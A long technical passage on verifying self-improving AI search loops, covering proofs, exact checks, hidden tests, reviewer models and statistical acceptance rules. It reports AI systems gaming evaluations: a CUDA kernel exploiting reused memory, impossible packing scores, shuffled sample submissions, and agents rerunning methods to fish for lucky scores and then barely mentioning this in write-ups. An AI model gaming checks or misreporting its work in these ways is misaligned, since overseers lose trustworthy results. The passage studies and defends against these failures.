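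How much the agent can see therefore explains only part of the pattern. An agent can quickly memorize answers only if it sees the examples or gets very detailed results about them. But a loop that returns almost nothing can still overfit a small search set. A proper test would keep the agent, instructions and search set the same and vary only the feedback, from one bit up to the full examples. Bertran and colleagues did this for one-bit feedback and exact scores and found no overfitting with either. Their runs with full access also changed the instructions, so the most important part of the range, from exact scores to full examples, remains untested.

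A builder can often avoid the choice by getting detail and scores from different data. In the classifier example, the agent could set aside 1,000 training images and study every mistake the classifier makes on them, while the search set returns only an accuracy or one bit. Similarly, a harness loop could show the proposer complete records from one group of tasks and score candidates on another. With only 30 tasks in total, both groups would be too small, and it would be better to collect more tasks.

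### A final test of a different kind

Hiding the examples doesn't help if the search set covers too narrow a range of situations. Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe a 2026 Anthropic project that shows this in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train unwanted behaviour out of small language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The ten behaviours included deception, agreeing with users' false beliefs and obeying instructions hidden in a document (prompt injection).

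The agents knew which benchmarks they had to improve but never saw the test examples. When they submitted a trained model, a separate evaluator returned the model's overall score, its score on each benchmark and a pass or fail for general ability. The held-out data was stored in an account that the agents did not have permission to read.

In one experiment, the agents had to improve a model's score on a single prompt-injection benchmark. The best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, the negative figure meaning that the model had become worse. In a larger experiment on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, three teams of agents each improved scores on a different benchmark, but their winning methods brought almost no average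 change on the measures they had not worked on. A selection set drawn from the same benchmark would not have revealed this, because it would have contained the same kind of prompt.

The main runs therefore used three to five benchmarks per behaviour. A method's overall score was the geometric mean of the share of the gap it closed on each benchmark. If any benchmark failed to improve, the score was zero, so an agent could not make up for that failure with a large gain on another benchmark.

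The final test then moved further from the search in three ways:

- **Another benchmark.** The agents never heard of it. For prompt injection, it tested models that use software tools, which the search benchmarks did not. The researchers used this benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it served as a selection set.
- **Behavioural audits.** In Petri, an auditing tool, one language model invents new scenarios and talks to the model under test, and a judge rates its worst behaviour in the conversation. Nobody used these results to choose a method in the main runs, so they served as the test set.
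- **Larger models.** The researchers applied the chosen methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals.

The top method from the search beat the original model on the additional benchmark for all ten behaviours. The chosen methods also did better in almost all the audits, and the gains persisted on the larger models. These results are much stronger evidence than a high score on new examples from the search benchmarks, although some tests were less demanding than others. The additional benchmark for power seeking, for instance, consisted of other games from a collection the agents had already worked on.

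The audits also showed that search scores exaggerated the later progress. For deception, the original model had an audit score of 7.5 out of 10, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the ranking reduced it to 5.4, and the winning method did no better, at 5.7. For prompt injection, the middle method reduced the score from 8.7 to 2.5 and the winner reduced it to 2.1. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of two behaviours, so they can't tell whether progress stopped or slowed. A builder could run a few such audits during a long search and stop when higher search scores no longer bring better audit results.

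The general-ability check was less sensitive. It rejected a model only if its score on a test of knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions was clearly below the original model's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a model whose score fell by less than about 11 to 13 points could still pass. All ten winning methods passed, although instruction-following scores fell for every one of them, by 9.5 to 12.0 points in five cases.

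Agents also exploited the scores without seeing any examples. Of 1,601 proposed methods, the researchers classed 39 as attempts to cheat. In 26 of these, the agent reran the same method to get a higher score by chance, and one such rerun reached the top three in its ranking. A controller can remove most of the benefit by recognizing resubmitted code and recording the average of its scores instead of the best.

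A later experiment used Petri scores to guide the search. A Claude Sonnet 5 agent tested more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best set closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released model. The 65% may be too high because it is the highest of many scores on the same audit that guided the search. An independent estimate would need a different kind of audit that played no part in choosing the training data.

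## Confirming that a high score reflects a real solution

Even with an isolated scorer, clean data and fixed splits, a program can earn a high score without doing its task. A packing program might break a rule that the scorer doesn't test, and another program might run fast because it skips the work. To detect such cases, the loop has to examine the candidate's answer, its behavior or its code.

The table lists six checks, roughly from the most to the least certain. Each depends on a specification, a statement of what counts as a correct solution. If the specification is wrong, a useless candidate can pass.

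| Check | What a pass guarantees | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | The program has the stated property for every input the statement covers | The formal statement, its assumptions and the proof checker |
| Exact verification | This particular answer meets every listed condition | The list of conditions |
| Limit on possible scores | The score is not beyond a known maximum | The argument for that maximum |
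| Hidden or randomized tests | The program rarely fails on inputs like those tested | The expected outputs and the way the scorer picks inputs |
| Re-running | The score doesn't come from an accident of one run | The same scorer, including its flaws |
| Review by a second model | The reviewer noticed nothing wrong | The reviewer's instructions and ability |

### Proofs about code

Suppose a loop is searching for a faster sorting routine. The builder can require that, for every possible list, the output is in ascending order and contains the same items as the input. The proposer then has to supply the routine and a proof that it meets this requirement, with the proof written in a formal language such as Lean or Rocq. A small program called a proof checker verifies the proof step by step. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if the language model writes nonsense,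 because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

The specification needs as much care as the proof. If a specification for sorting doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input, a very fast routine that always returns an empty list will meet it.

Such proofs used to take years of expert work, which ruled them out for most loops. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude started from the libraries' fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software"), Claude turned those tests into formal statements and proved that 239 entry points cannot crash under the stated conditions.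 Rocq checked the proofs. When Claude found a bug, it repaired the code and proved the new version. One bug in an image decoder appeared only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory, so ordinary testing was unlikely to find it.

These proofs cover single-threaded programs for RISC-V processors, running in a model of Linux. They also cover only the stated properties, so an image decoder proven never to crash could still return a blank picture for every file. To confirm a speed-up, a loop would need a separate proof that the new code gives the same output as the old code for every input.

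Language models can write the formal statements too, but judging whether a statement is right is hard. *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested Claude Code on CLEVER, a set of programming problems in Lean. Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems, but only 81.3% also passed the benchmark's stricter scoring. Letting the proposer in a loop choose its own statement creates a further problem, because the quickest way to get a valid proof is to choose an easy statement.

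The builder should therefore fix the statement in advance and have the loop confirm that the proof proves that statement. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, a comparison program confirmed that the theorem Claude had proved matched the statement in Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics. The proof also used only Lean's three standard axioms, so it did not assume the result through an extra axiom.

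Proof checkers have bugs as well. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. It relied on a bug in Lean's kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that a malicious program could make the kernel accept a proof of "False", or of any other statement. A loop using that version could have accepted any program. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after they received a minimal example, according to an account quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. In September, Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) listed fixes for three more such bugs, all found by using AI to attack the checker.

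An improvement loop tends to exploit such bugs, like any other flaw that raises the score. Checking each proof with two independently written kernels helps because a bug in one is unlikely to be present in the other, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. But Kumar also showed that a single proof could exploit Lean's bug together with an unrelated one in nanoda, a separate checker. The archive should keep the proofs so that the loop can recheck them after a bug is fixed.

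No proof can confirm the image classifier's accuracy, because nobody has formally defined what counts as a picture of a cat. A proof could still establish properties of the scoring code, for example that it gives a score of zero unless it receives exactly 1,000 predictions.

### Exact checks of a single answer

Many mathematical tasks require no proof about the candidate program, because only its answer matters. The program can find a packing or a formula by any method, and a short piece of trusted code then checks the result.

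AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices is a good example. Each matrix has 16 entries. The method forms 48 products, each a weighted sum of entries from the first matrix times a weighted sum of entries from the second, and combines them into the 16 entries of the result. It is correct for all matrices if its weights satisfy

Σᵣ uᵣ(i) · vᵣ(j) · wᵣ(k) = T(i, j, k)

for every i, j and k from 1 to 16, where r runs over the 48 products. The weights u and v apply to the entries of the two matrices, and w says how much each product contributes to each entry of the result. T is 1 if entry i times entry j belongs in entry k of the result, and 0 otherwise. That makes 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 equations. A computer can check them in an instant, and they settle the matter for every pair of 4 × 4 matrices.

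The search uses decimal approximations, so Novikov and colleagues rounded each weight to the nearest whole or half number before checking that the equations held exactly. Exactness matters because, for some matrix sizes, methods with too few multiplications can come as close as desired to the right answer without ever reaching it, and a scorer that allowed small errors would accept them. The check does not measure speed, and a method with fewer multiplications can run more slowly if it needs many more additions.

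The circle packing problem that Ishibashi and colleagues used can be checked with simple geometry. Each of the 26 circles must stay inside four walls, and none of the 325 pairs may overlap, which gives 429 conditions. The tolerance matters here too. If the scorer ignores overlaps of up to a millionth, enlarging every radius by half a millionth adds 0.000013 to the score, which is more than the gap between several of the best results in the experiment.

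The code should also confirm that each condition holds instead of searching for one that fails. In most programming languages, any ordering comparison with "not a number" is false. A search for overlaps would therefore find none in a packing made of such values, but a test that every pair is far enough apart would reject it.

### Limits on possible scores

Checking a score against an upper limit is much cruder than an exact check, but it often takes only one line of code. For example, when 26 circles are packed in a unit square, their total area is at most 1. For a fixed total area, the sum of the radii is largest when all circles are equal, so any score above √(26/π), or about 2.877, is false.

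Ishibashi and colleagues used a looser limit, discarding scores above 3 before they compared runs without review. This removed the scores above ten billion but would have kept a false score of 2.7, which would beat every known packing by a wide margin. A limit adds little when an exact check is available.

Limits are more useful for checking speed, because no short check can confirm that a program is truly fast. Suppose a candidate program adds two lists of 100 million four-byte numbers. It has to read 800 MB and write 400 MB, which takes at least 0.6 milliseconds on a graphics processor that moves 2 TB per second. If the original program takes 0.9 milliseconds, a correct candidate can be at most 1.5 times as fast, so a reported speed-up of 100 times means that something is wrong with the measurement.

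A limit used to reject impossible scores has to come from a proof or from physics. Before AlphaEvolve, the best known method for multiplying two 4×4 complex matrices needed 49 multiplications. A check that treated this record as the limit would have rejected AlphaEvolve's method, which needs 48. A score that beats the record can still trigger closer inspection.

### Hidden and randomized tests

No set of tests covers every input, but a candidate can't be tailored to tests that the search had no access to. If a program passes 300 randomly chosen tests, its failure rate on inputs of that kind is below 1% with 95% confidence, because a program that fails 1% of the time would pass all 300 only about one time in 20. Testing many candidates weakens this guarantee. If 1,000 candidates are each given 300 new tests, we can be 95% confident only that every candidate that passes them all has a failure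 rate below about 3.3%.

Tests can still miss failures on rare inputs. A sorting routine that fails only on lists of more than a million items will pass every test on shorter lists. The builder can add tests for such cases, but only for the ones they think of.

For some tasks, a random test gives a much stronger guarantee. To check whether C is the product of two large matrices A and B, the scorer can pick a random list r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr. This takes far less work than multiplying the matrices again. In exact arithmetic, if C is wrong anywhere, the comparison reveals it at least half the time, so a wrong product has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 such tests. The guarantee holds however the candidate produced C, as long as the scorer picks r afterwards.

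Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to speed up part of an AI model's code. The loop compared every candidate with the original code on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs.

Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer (2025) had a flaw in its tests. This loop rewrote common machine-learning operations as CUDA kernels, small programs for Nvidia graphics processors. In February 2025 the company announced speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. Outside programmers soon examined the published kernels and found that one with a reported speed-up of about 150 times was three times slower than the ordinary version. Sakana AI acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

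The exploit appears to have worked through reused memory. The evaluation code first ran the trusted version of the operation, which left the right answer in the processor's memory. When the candidate kernel allocated memory for its own output, it received the same block with the answer still inside. A kernel that did little or no work could then return the right answer almost immediately.

It was reasonable to require that a kernel's output match the trusted version's. The failure occurred because both ran in the same memory. A scorer can prevent this by running the candidate kernel in a separate process, filling the output memory with junk values beforehand, and computing the trusted answer only after the candidate has finished.

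### Running a candidate again

Re-running catches scores that depend on conditions specific to the original run. Suppose a training script reports 91% accuracy because it loaded a better classifier's weights from an old cache folder. If the controller reruns the script in an empty container, the accuracy drops to about 86%. Timing a program again on an otherwise idle machine can also show that it only seemed fast because the programs it was compared with had slowed down.

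An exact repeat usually reproduces a hack. The reported 150-fold speed-up would probably have appeared on every run with the same evaluation code, because the leftover answer would have been there each time. People found the error when they ran the kernel with different code. A repeat is more informative if it changes something that shouldn't matter to a real solution, such as the order of the tests, the machine or the program that does the timing.

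### Review by a second model: the Vesper experiment

When the builder can't write an exact condition, a second language model can read the candidate's code and judge whether it does the task. In Vesper, Ishibashi and colleagues' system, an independent agent inspects each candidate after scoring and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluation. If the agent flags a candidate as a hack, the loop excludes it from the pool of possible parents.

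The stronger proposer was OpenAI's gpt-5.2-codex. The weaker one was gpt-5.1-codex-mini, a cheaper model that also did all the reviewing. Each condition had two runs, each with a budget of 40 million tokens. In half the conditions, the proposer could also search a database of earlier attempts. The candidate counts and flagged rates below are averages of the two runs, and the score is the better of the two after removing values above 3.

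| Proposer | Database | Review | Candidates | Flagged | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | No | Yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
| Stronger | No | No | 452 | – | 2.63599 |
| Stronger | Yes | Yes | 568 | 16.6% | 2.63110 |
| Stronger | Yes | No | 742 | – | 2.63599 |
| Weaker | No | Yes | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |
| Weaker | No | No | 110 | – | 2.63586 |
| Weaker | Yes | Yes | 87 | 0% | 2.61232 |
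| Weaker | Yes | No | 90 | – | 2.63598 |

The review stopped the hacks that had scored above ten billion. With the review in place, the stronger model's highest raw score was within the possible range in both conditions.

The paper's table doesn't support the claim in its text that review improved the stronger model's result. After the simple limit removed the impossible scores, the result with review was tied in one pair of conditions and slightly worse in the other. The text also reports that 29 of 352 candidates (8.2%) were flagged, while the table lists 26 of 338, perhaps because the text describes only one of the two runs.

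The scores are a poor measure of how much review helps. Three of the four conditions with the stronger model ended at exactly 2.63599, which suggests that the task has little room for improvement. The weaker model did worse with review in both pairs. Ishibashi and colleagues attribute this to the tokens used for reviewing, but that reduced the number of candidates by only 3% and 8%. False alarms can't explain it either, because the reviewer flagged nothing. With two runs per condition, the difference could easily be due to luck.

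For the stronger model, review cut the number of candidates by about a quarter, from 452 to 338 in one pair and from 742 to 568 in the other. The size of this drop depends on how the budget is measured. The experiment counted all tokens equally, although the stronger model's tokens cost $9.77 per million and the reviewer's cost $1.05. In the first pair, each candidate used about 29,000 more tokens with review than without. If the reviewer used all of those extra tokens, review would have cut the number of candidates by only about 3% under a budget in dollars.

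Ishibashi and colleagues also conclude that more capable models hack more often. The weaker model's results support part of this, because its raw scores stayed within the possible range even without review. Its zero in the table therefore isn't simply the result of a reviewer missing blatant hacks by its own model. But the comparison covers only two models on one problem. Vesper's starting repository also contained both the algorithm and the evaluation code, so a more isolated scorer might have prevented some of the hacks.

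The experiment's other results make the lost candidates look less important. OpenEvolve, which gets each change from a single model reply, produced 1,510 candidates with the stronger model and the same token budget, but its best score was only 2.54142. Vesper's agents tested and corrected their code before submitting it, which used several times as many tokens per candidate, and they did much better with far fewer candidates.

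Up to four agents worked at once, each in its own Git worktree, a separate working folder that shares the repository's stored history. This made runs 3.2 to 3.9 times faster, for example cutting an estimated 69.7 hours to 20.0. The researchers estimated the longer time by adding up the agents' individual times, not by timing a single agent working alone, so the true gain was smaller if the agents slowed one another down.

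Vesper didn't need a reviewer for circle packing, because the 429 conditions determine whether a packing is valid. Testing the flagged candidates against those conditions could have shown how many were false alarms. Without this check, the flagged rates combine real hacks with false alarms and leave out the hacks the reviewer missed.

### Review before the code runs

*Frontis-MA1* (2026) trains a language model with 35 billion parameters to write and improve machine-learning programs. During reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to earn higher rewards, a second model, OpenAI's o3-mini, checks each program for hacks before it enters the sandbox. If o3-mini detects a hack, the system gives the program a reward of −0.5 without running it. Programs with a valid score earn between 0 and 1.

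The project added this check because training on difficult tasks had stalled at a very low reward. In one typical hack, the model randomly shuffled the rows of the sample submission that comes with each task and submitted the result as its solution.

The smaller models in early experiments were especially prone to shuffling a sample file, which is the opposite of Vesper's finding, but the two hacks are quite different. Shuffling the file takes no skill and earns a little reward for a model that can't solve the task, while getting an impossible score from a packing program requires finding a real flaw in the evaluation. A builder therefore can't assume that a proposer is safe because it is weak or because it is strong.

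Reviewing code before it runs prevents flagged code from doing harm or using a graphics processor. But the reviewer can't see the score, the output or the program's behavior. A program that looks normal and then reports an impossible result would pass the review in *Frontis-MA1*, though a later check could still catch it.

Mistakes also have different effects in the two systems. If Vesper's reviewer wrongly flags a good packing, the search loses one possible parent. In *Frontis-MA1*, a mistaken penalty teaches the model to avoid similar legitimate programs. Training also rewards any hack that o3-mini misses, so the model could gradually learn to write similar hacks. *Frontis-MA1* describes the review only for training, not for its later search, and gives no error rates.

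### Missed hacks and false alarms

Research on ordinary software bugs gives some idea of how much a reviewing model can miss. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) studied logic bugs, in which a program breaks a rule implied by its design but not enforced by any automatic test. Evaluation hacks are similar in that the code usually runs without an error.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test with 21 known bugs. The models had three runs per bug and had to submit an input that made the faulty version behave differently from the repaired one. Claude Mythos 5 found 11 by reviewing the source code alone. When the researchers also told it which rule the code was supposed to follow, it found 20. A builder should therefore give the reviewer a precise list of the task's rules instead of just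 asking whether a candidate cheats.

The choice of reviewer also made a large difference. Without the rules, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of the newer models may have memorized bugs from their training data, but the order was the same on the nine bugs that no model recognized, of which they found zero, one and five, respectively. Using a cheap model to review a more capable proposer's work, as Vesper did, saves money but may miss subtler hacks.

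Reported flaws can turn out to be false alarms, as happened with the open-source program curl. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports of possible security flaws from Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Of the 34 he had analyzed, 19 weren't security flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Anthropic had been sending unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything, so this rate is probably high. A loop that acts on a reviewer's first verdict faces much the same problem, because that verdict is also unverified.

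Even a fairly accurate reviewer raises many false alarms when hacks are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidate programs are hacks, and the reviewer catches 90% of hacks but also flags 5% of honest programs. On average, it will flag 18 hacks and 49 honest programs. If it reviews only the 40 programs that beat the incumbent, and these include all 20 hacks, it will flag 18 hacks and one honest program. Either way, two hacks get through, and they have some of the highest scores.

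The builder can reduce false alarms by asking the reviewer for evidence that a program can test, as the study of logic bugs did. The evidence might be two overlapping circles in a packing, or a list that a sorting routine puts in the wrong order. The controller runs the test and rejects the candidate if the reviewer was right. If the reviewer flags a candidate but can't produce evidence, the controller can keep the candidate out of the pool of parents and send it to a stronger reviewer or a person.

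Holding a flagged candidate is better than deleting it because a real discovery can look like a hack. A reviewer that had read in the literature that 49 multiplications was the best possible might well have flagged AlphaEvolve's algorithm, which uses 48. Checking the 4,096 equations would then have shown that the algorithm was correct.

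## Deciding whether a measured gain is real

A candidate can score higher than the incumbent without being better, even when it doesn't cheat, the data is clean and the scorer is isolated. The 1,000 search images may just happen to suit it. Keeping such a candidate is a false acceptance, and the acceptance rule is the last chance to prevent it.

Most loops keep a candidate if its score rose. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) finds this rule in nearly all self-improving agents. It argues that using the rule for hundreds of rounds amounts to p-hacking, in which a researcher tests many hypotheses on one dataset and keeps those that look significant.

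### How often a useless change passes

Suppose an edit to the training script changes some of the classifier's answers without making it more accurate. On 60 of the 1,000 search images, only one of the two versions is right. On the other 940, both are right or both are wrong, so those images don't help show which version is better. Each version is equally likely to be the right one on any of the 60. The edited version scores higher if it is right on at least 31 of them, which happens about 45% of the time.

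Harmful edits often pass too. If an edit lowers true accuracy by half a point, the candidate wins 27.5 of the 60 disagreements on average, but it still scores higher by chance about 22% of the time.

How quickly such changes build up depends on how the loop scores the incumbent. If it keeps the incumbent's old score, each lucky acceptance raises the score that later candidates must beat, and about four of 100 equally good candidates with unrelated measurement errors will set a new record. If it reruns the incumbent each round, and the system gives different answers on each run, as language-model agents usually do, the score to beat falls back after a lucky acceptance. The chance of a false acceptance then stays near 45% per round.

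A paired test gives the probability that a candidate no better than the current version would do at least as well as the one tested. Suppose that, on 1,000 tasks, the candidate solves 36 that the current version fails and fails 24 that the current version solves, a gain of 1.2 points. A candidate that was no better would do at least that well about 8% of the time. To pass at the usual 5% level, the candidate would need 37 wins and 23 losses, a gain of 1.4 points. SICA's rise from 47% to 53% is about three more of its 50 tasks, and even three wins with no losses would happen by chance one time in eight.

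### Why one test is not enough

A significance test at the 5% level is valid for one candidate chosen without looking at the search set. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) identifies three ways a loop violates this condition: it picks the best of several candidates, tests over many rounds, and proposes candidates in response to earlier results on the same data.

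Picking the highest-scoring of several candidates favours the luckiest. If a round produces eight candidates that are exactly as good as the incumbent, each of the nine versions is equally likely to get the top score. Leaving ties aside, the loop therefore replaces the incumbent in eight rounds out of nine on average.

An agent can create the same problem by repeating one method and reporting the best run. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes this happening in InnovationEval, the research organization Epoch AI's test of whether agents can invent a new way to train language models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 GPU hours. When they struggled to make progress, both repeated nearly identical training runs, so a useless method could look better by chance. Their transcripts show that both recognized this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described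 its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

After Epoch AI excluded the gains from these reruns and adjusted for slower training, the rest of Sol's method achieved 15% of the improvement from a recent human-designed method, and Fable 5's method achieved none. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. A loop's controller should therefore count the runs itself and use their average, as it should for the resubmitted methods in Anthropic's alignment experiments.

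False acceptances accumulate over many rounds of testing, even if each round tests a single candidate on new data. Among 100 useless candidates, a test with a 5% false-positive rate will accept five on average, and the chance that it accepts at least one is 99.4%.

The Bonferroni correction handles both problems by dividing the error level by the number of tests. In a run of 200 rounds with eight candidates each, every test gets a level of 0.05/1,600, or about 0.003%. The chance of any false acceptance in the run is then at most 5%. But a candidate with 60 disagreements would need to win 46 of them to pass, a gain of 3.2 points. The builder also has to know the number of tests in advance.

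Correction is harder when the agent bases new proposals on earlier results. Suppose it tries 100 useless edits. About 16 of them will score at least one standard error above the incumbent, and the agent then combines those 16 into one script. If their effects add up, the combined gain is at least 16 times the standard error of a single edit. The standard error of the combined gain is only four times as large as that of a single edit, because independent errors partly cancel. The combined script therefore scores at least four standard errors above the incumbent. A standard test would put the probability of such a result at about one in 30,000, even though the script is no better than the incumbent and its gain would disappear on new images.

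The Bonferroni correction doesn't solve this, because its threshold for 1,600 tests is also about four standard errors, and 25 such edits together would reach five. Sun and colleagues prove a version of this result for an agent that sees only which candidates the loop accepted. For a broad family of rules, the required evidence must grow with the number of acceptances. Otherwise, a capable enough agent will eventually get a useless change accepted.

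Ordinary proposers are not that sophisticated, and in AIRA2's runs noise did far more damage than adaptive overfitting. New labelled data in every round would remove the problem, but such data is rarely available. A larger search set reduces the noise, but the number of comparisons keeps growing during the run.

### PACE: a bet on every disagreement

PACE (Paired Anytime-valid Commit Evaluation) compares the candidate with the incumbent one item at a time and keeps a running stake. With its default settings, it has four steps.

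1. Start with a stake of 1.
2. Run both versions on the same item. If both are right or both are wrong, move on to the next item.
3. If only the candidate is right, multiply the stake by 1.5. If only the incumbent is right, multiply it by 0.5.
4. Accept the candidate as soon as the stake reaches 20. If the items run out first, keep the incumbent.

The factors 1.5 and 0.5 come from betting half the stake each time, and the threshold of 20 is 1 divided by the 5% error level. Eight straight wins are enough to pass the threshold, because seven bring the stake to 17.1 and eight bring it to 25.6. A candidate with one early loss needs ten wins.

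If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, each bet is at least as likely to shrink the stake by half as to grow it by half, so the stake's average never rises above its starting value of 1. Because the stake also can't be negative, its chance of reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the test runs. The loop can therefore check the evidence after every item and stop when there is enough, which an ordinary test doesn't allow.

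This guarantee covers one candidate at a time. Out of 100 useless candidates, PACE could still falsely accept five on average. The proof also doesn't cover reusing the same items to generate later candidates, which ZayxShawn treats as a question for experiments.

The size of the bet determines which gains the test can detect. With a bet of half the stake, one win and one loss together shrink the stake by a quarter, so it tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than 63% of the disagreements. A classifier that reliably wins 60% of them is better, by 1.2 points in the example above, but its stake tends to shrink. ZayxShawn says a marginal gain needs many disagreements, but for this classifier even an unlimited supply would usually not be enough. Betting one fifth of the stake lowers the break-even point to 55%, though even a candidate that wins every disagreement would then need 17 of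 them to pass.

ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. In each round, a separate model proposed one edit to the small model's instructions for solving school mathematics problems. The acceptance rule used 40 problems, and ZayxShawn used 120 others to check whether each accepted edit had really helped.

In one experiment, the starting instructions contained a harmful sentence, and removing it produced a large gain. Over five runs with each model size, a simple rule that kept every higher score accepted about three changes per run, and 30–42% of those acceptances were false. PACE accepted only the real improvement and used about 18% fewer evaluations because it stopped early. On the largest model, accuracy rose by 74 percentage points with PACE and 54 with the simple rule, but the simple rule's gain varied so much between runs that the difference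 could be luck. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of problems did as well as PACE.

The other experiment had no large gain to find, and the model's answers varied from run to run. The simple rule accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72–100% of them were false. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy as a result. PACE accepted fewer than one edit per run and left accuracy almost unchanged.

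These tests favour a strict rule. Eight wins are a fifth of a 40-problem set, so PACE could accept only edits that looked much better. When ZayxShawn made the harmful sentence milder, the true gain was about 18 points. PACE achieved 14 points and the simple rule achieved all 18, although 17% of the simple rule's acceptances were false. Most gains late in a search are far smaller than 18 points.

### REUSE: one error budget for the whole run

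Sun and colleagues designed REUSE to limit the chance of even one false acceptance in a run, including errors that arise because the proposer learns from earlier decisions.

1. Before the run, the builder sets aside a fixed evaluation set and chooses a total error budget, for example 5%.
2. In each round, the proposer writes up to K candidates. It can study a separate development set as closely as it likes.
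3. The controller compares each candidate with the incumbent on the evaluation set, using the paired test on their disagreements.
4. It accepts a candidate only if the result meets that round's error level. If several qualify, it takes the one with the largest measured gain.
5. The proposer learns only which candidate the loop accepted, if any, and never sees a score from the evaluation set.

As with one-bit feedback, the guarantee comes from counting the possible histories of decisions. REUSE divides the budget among all of them. In round t, after p acceptances, each comparison receives

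δ = α · w · v / ( C(t − 1, p) · Kᵖ⁺¹ )

where α is the total budget, w = 1/(t(t + 1)) and v = 1/((p + 1)(p + 2)). C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose which p of the earlier rounds ended in an acceptance.

The factor w divides the error budget among the rounds, and v divides it among the possible numbers of acceptances. Each set of shares adds up to 1, so the budget never runs out however long the search lasts. Each of the p acceptances could have gone to any of K candidates, which gives C(t − 1, p) · Kᵖ possible histories. The extra K covers the candidates in the current round.

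By default, half of δ goes to the decision and the other half to an estimate of how large the gain is at minimum. The smallest gain that the test can reliably detect is then about

√( 2 · d · ln(2/δ) / n )

where n is the number of evaluation items and d is the share of items on which the candidate and the incumbent differ. With a 5% budget and eight candidates per round, δ is about 0.0016 in the first round. In round 200, after three acceptances, it is about 10⁻¹⁷. The table gives the detectable gain for a candidate that differs from the incumbent on 10% of items.

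| Point in the run | 2,000 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1, eight candidates per round | 2.7 points | 1.2 points |
| Round 200 after three acceptances, eight candidates per round | 6.3 points | 2.8 points |
| First test, one candidate per test | 2.3 points | 1.0 point |
| Fourth test after three acceptances, one candidate per test | 3.1 points | 1.4 points |

Making the level 100 trillion times stricter raises the smallest detectable gain by a factor of only 2.4. Even that may be too much for a mature search, in which real gains are usually small. In the classifier example, with 1,000 images and 60 disagreements, a candidate in round 200 after three acceptances would have to win all 60. Judging by the last row of the table, a search could get around this by testing rarely, and testing only candidates that have already done well on other data.

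Sun and colleagues used that approach in their main experiment. A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters edited a program that predicts the type of forest on a plot of land from data such as elevation and soil. Each run lasted 200 rounds with up to eight candidates per round. The researchers repeated every run 30 times with different evaluation sets. They tested each accepted change on 50,000 held-out records and counted it as false if it brought no improvement.

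| Acceptance rule | Final gain, 2,000 items | False / all acceptances | Final gain, 10,000 items | False / all acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score | 7.04 points | 75 / 390 | 7.19 points | 71 / 426 |
| 5% test per candidate | 6.45 points | 4 / 193 | 7.23 points | 3 / 243 |
| Bonferroni | 2.35 points | 0 / 38 | 6.90 points | 0 / 194 |
| REUSE | 7.02 points | 0 / 97 | 7.19 points | 0 / 177 |

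The 5% test in the second row stands in for PACE. It has the same error level for each candidate but uses a fixed number of items instead of a running stake.

On 2,000 items, REUSE matched the gain from choosing the best score with about a quarter as many acceptances, none of them false. Its accepted changes averaged about 2.2 points, compared with 0.5 when choosing the best score. REUSE first screened candidates on a development set of 20,000 records. In a follow-up with ten new runs, it ran only about four tests per run on the evaluation set. The Bonferroni rule tested all eight candidates in every round without screening them first.

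The screening probably explains most of REUSE's advantage over the Bonferroni correction. Sun and colleagues also tried a version of REUSE that tested one candidate on the evaluation set in every round. It made no false acceptances, but on 2,000 items it accepted 30 changes over the 30 runs, fewer than the Bonferroni rule's 38. On 10,000 items it accepted 100, about half as many as the Bonferroni rule. A Bonferroni correction for a small, fixed number of screened candidates might have done as well as REUSE, but would lack the guarantee against adaptive proposals.

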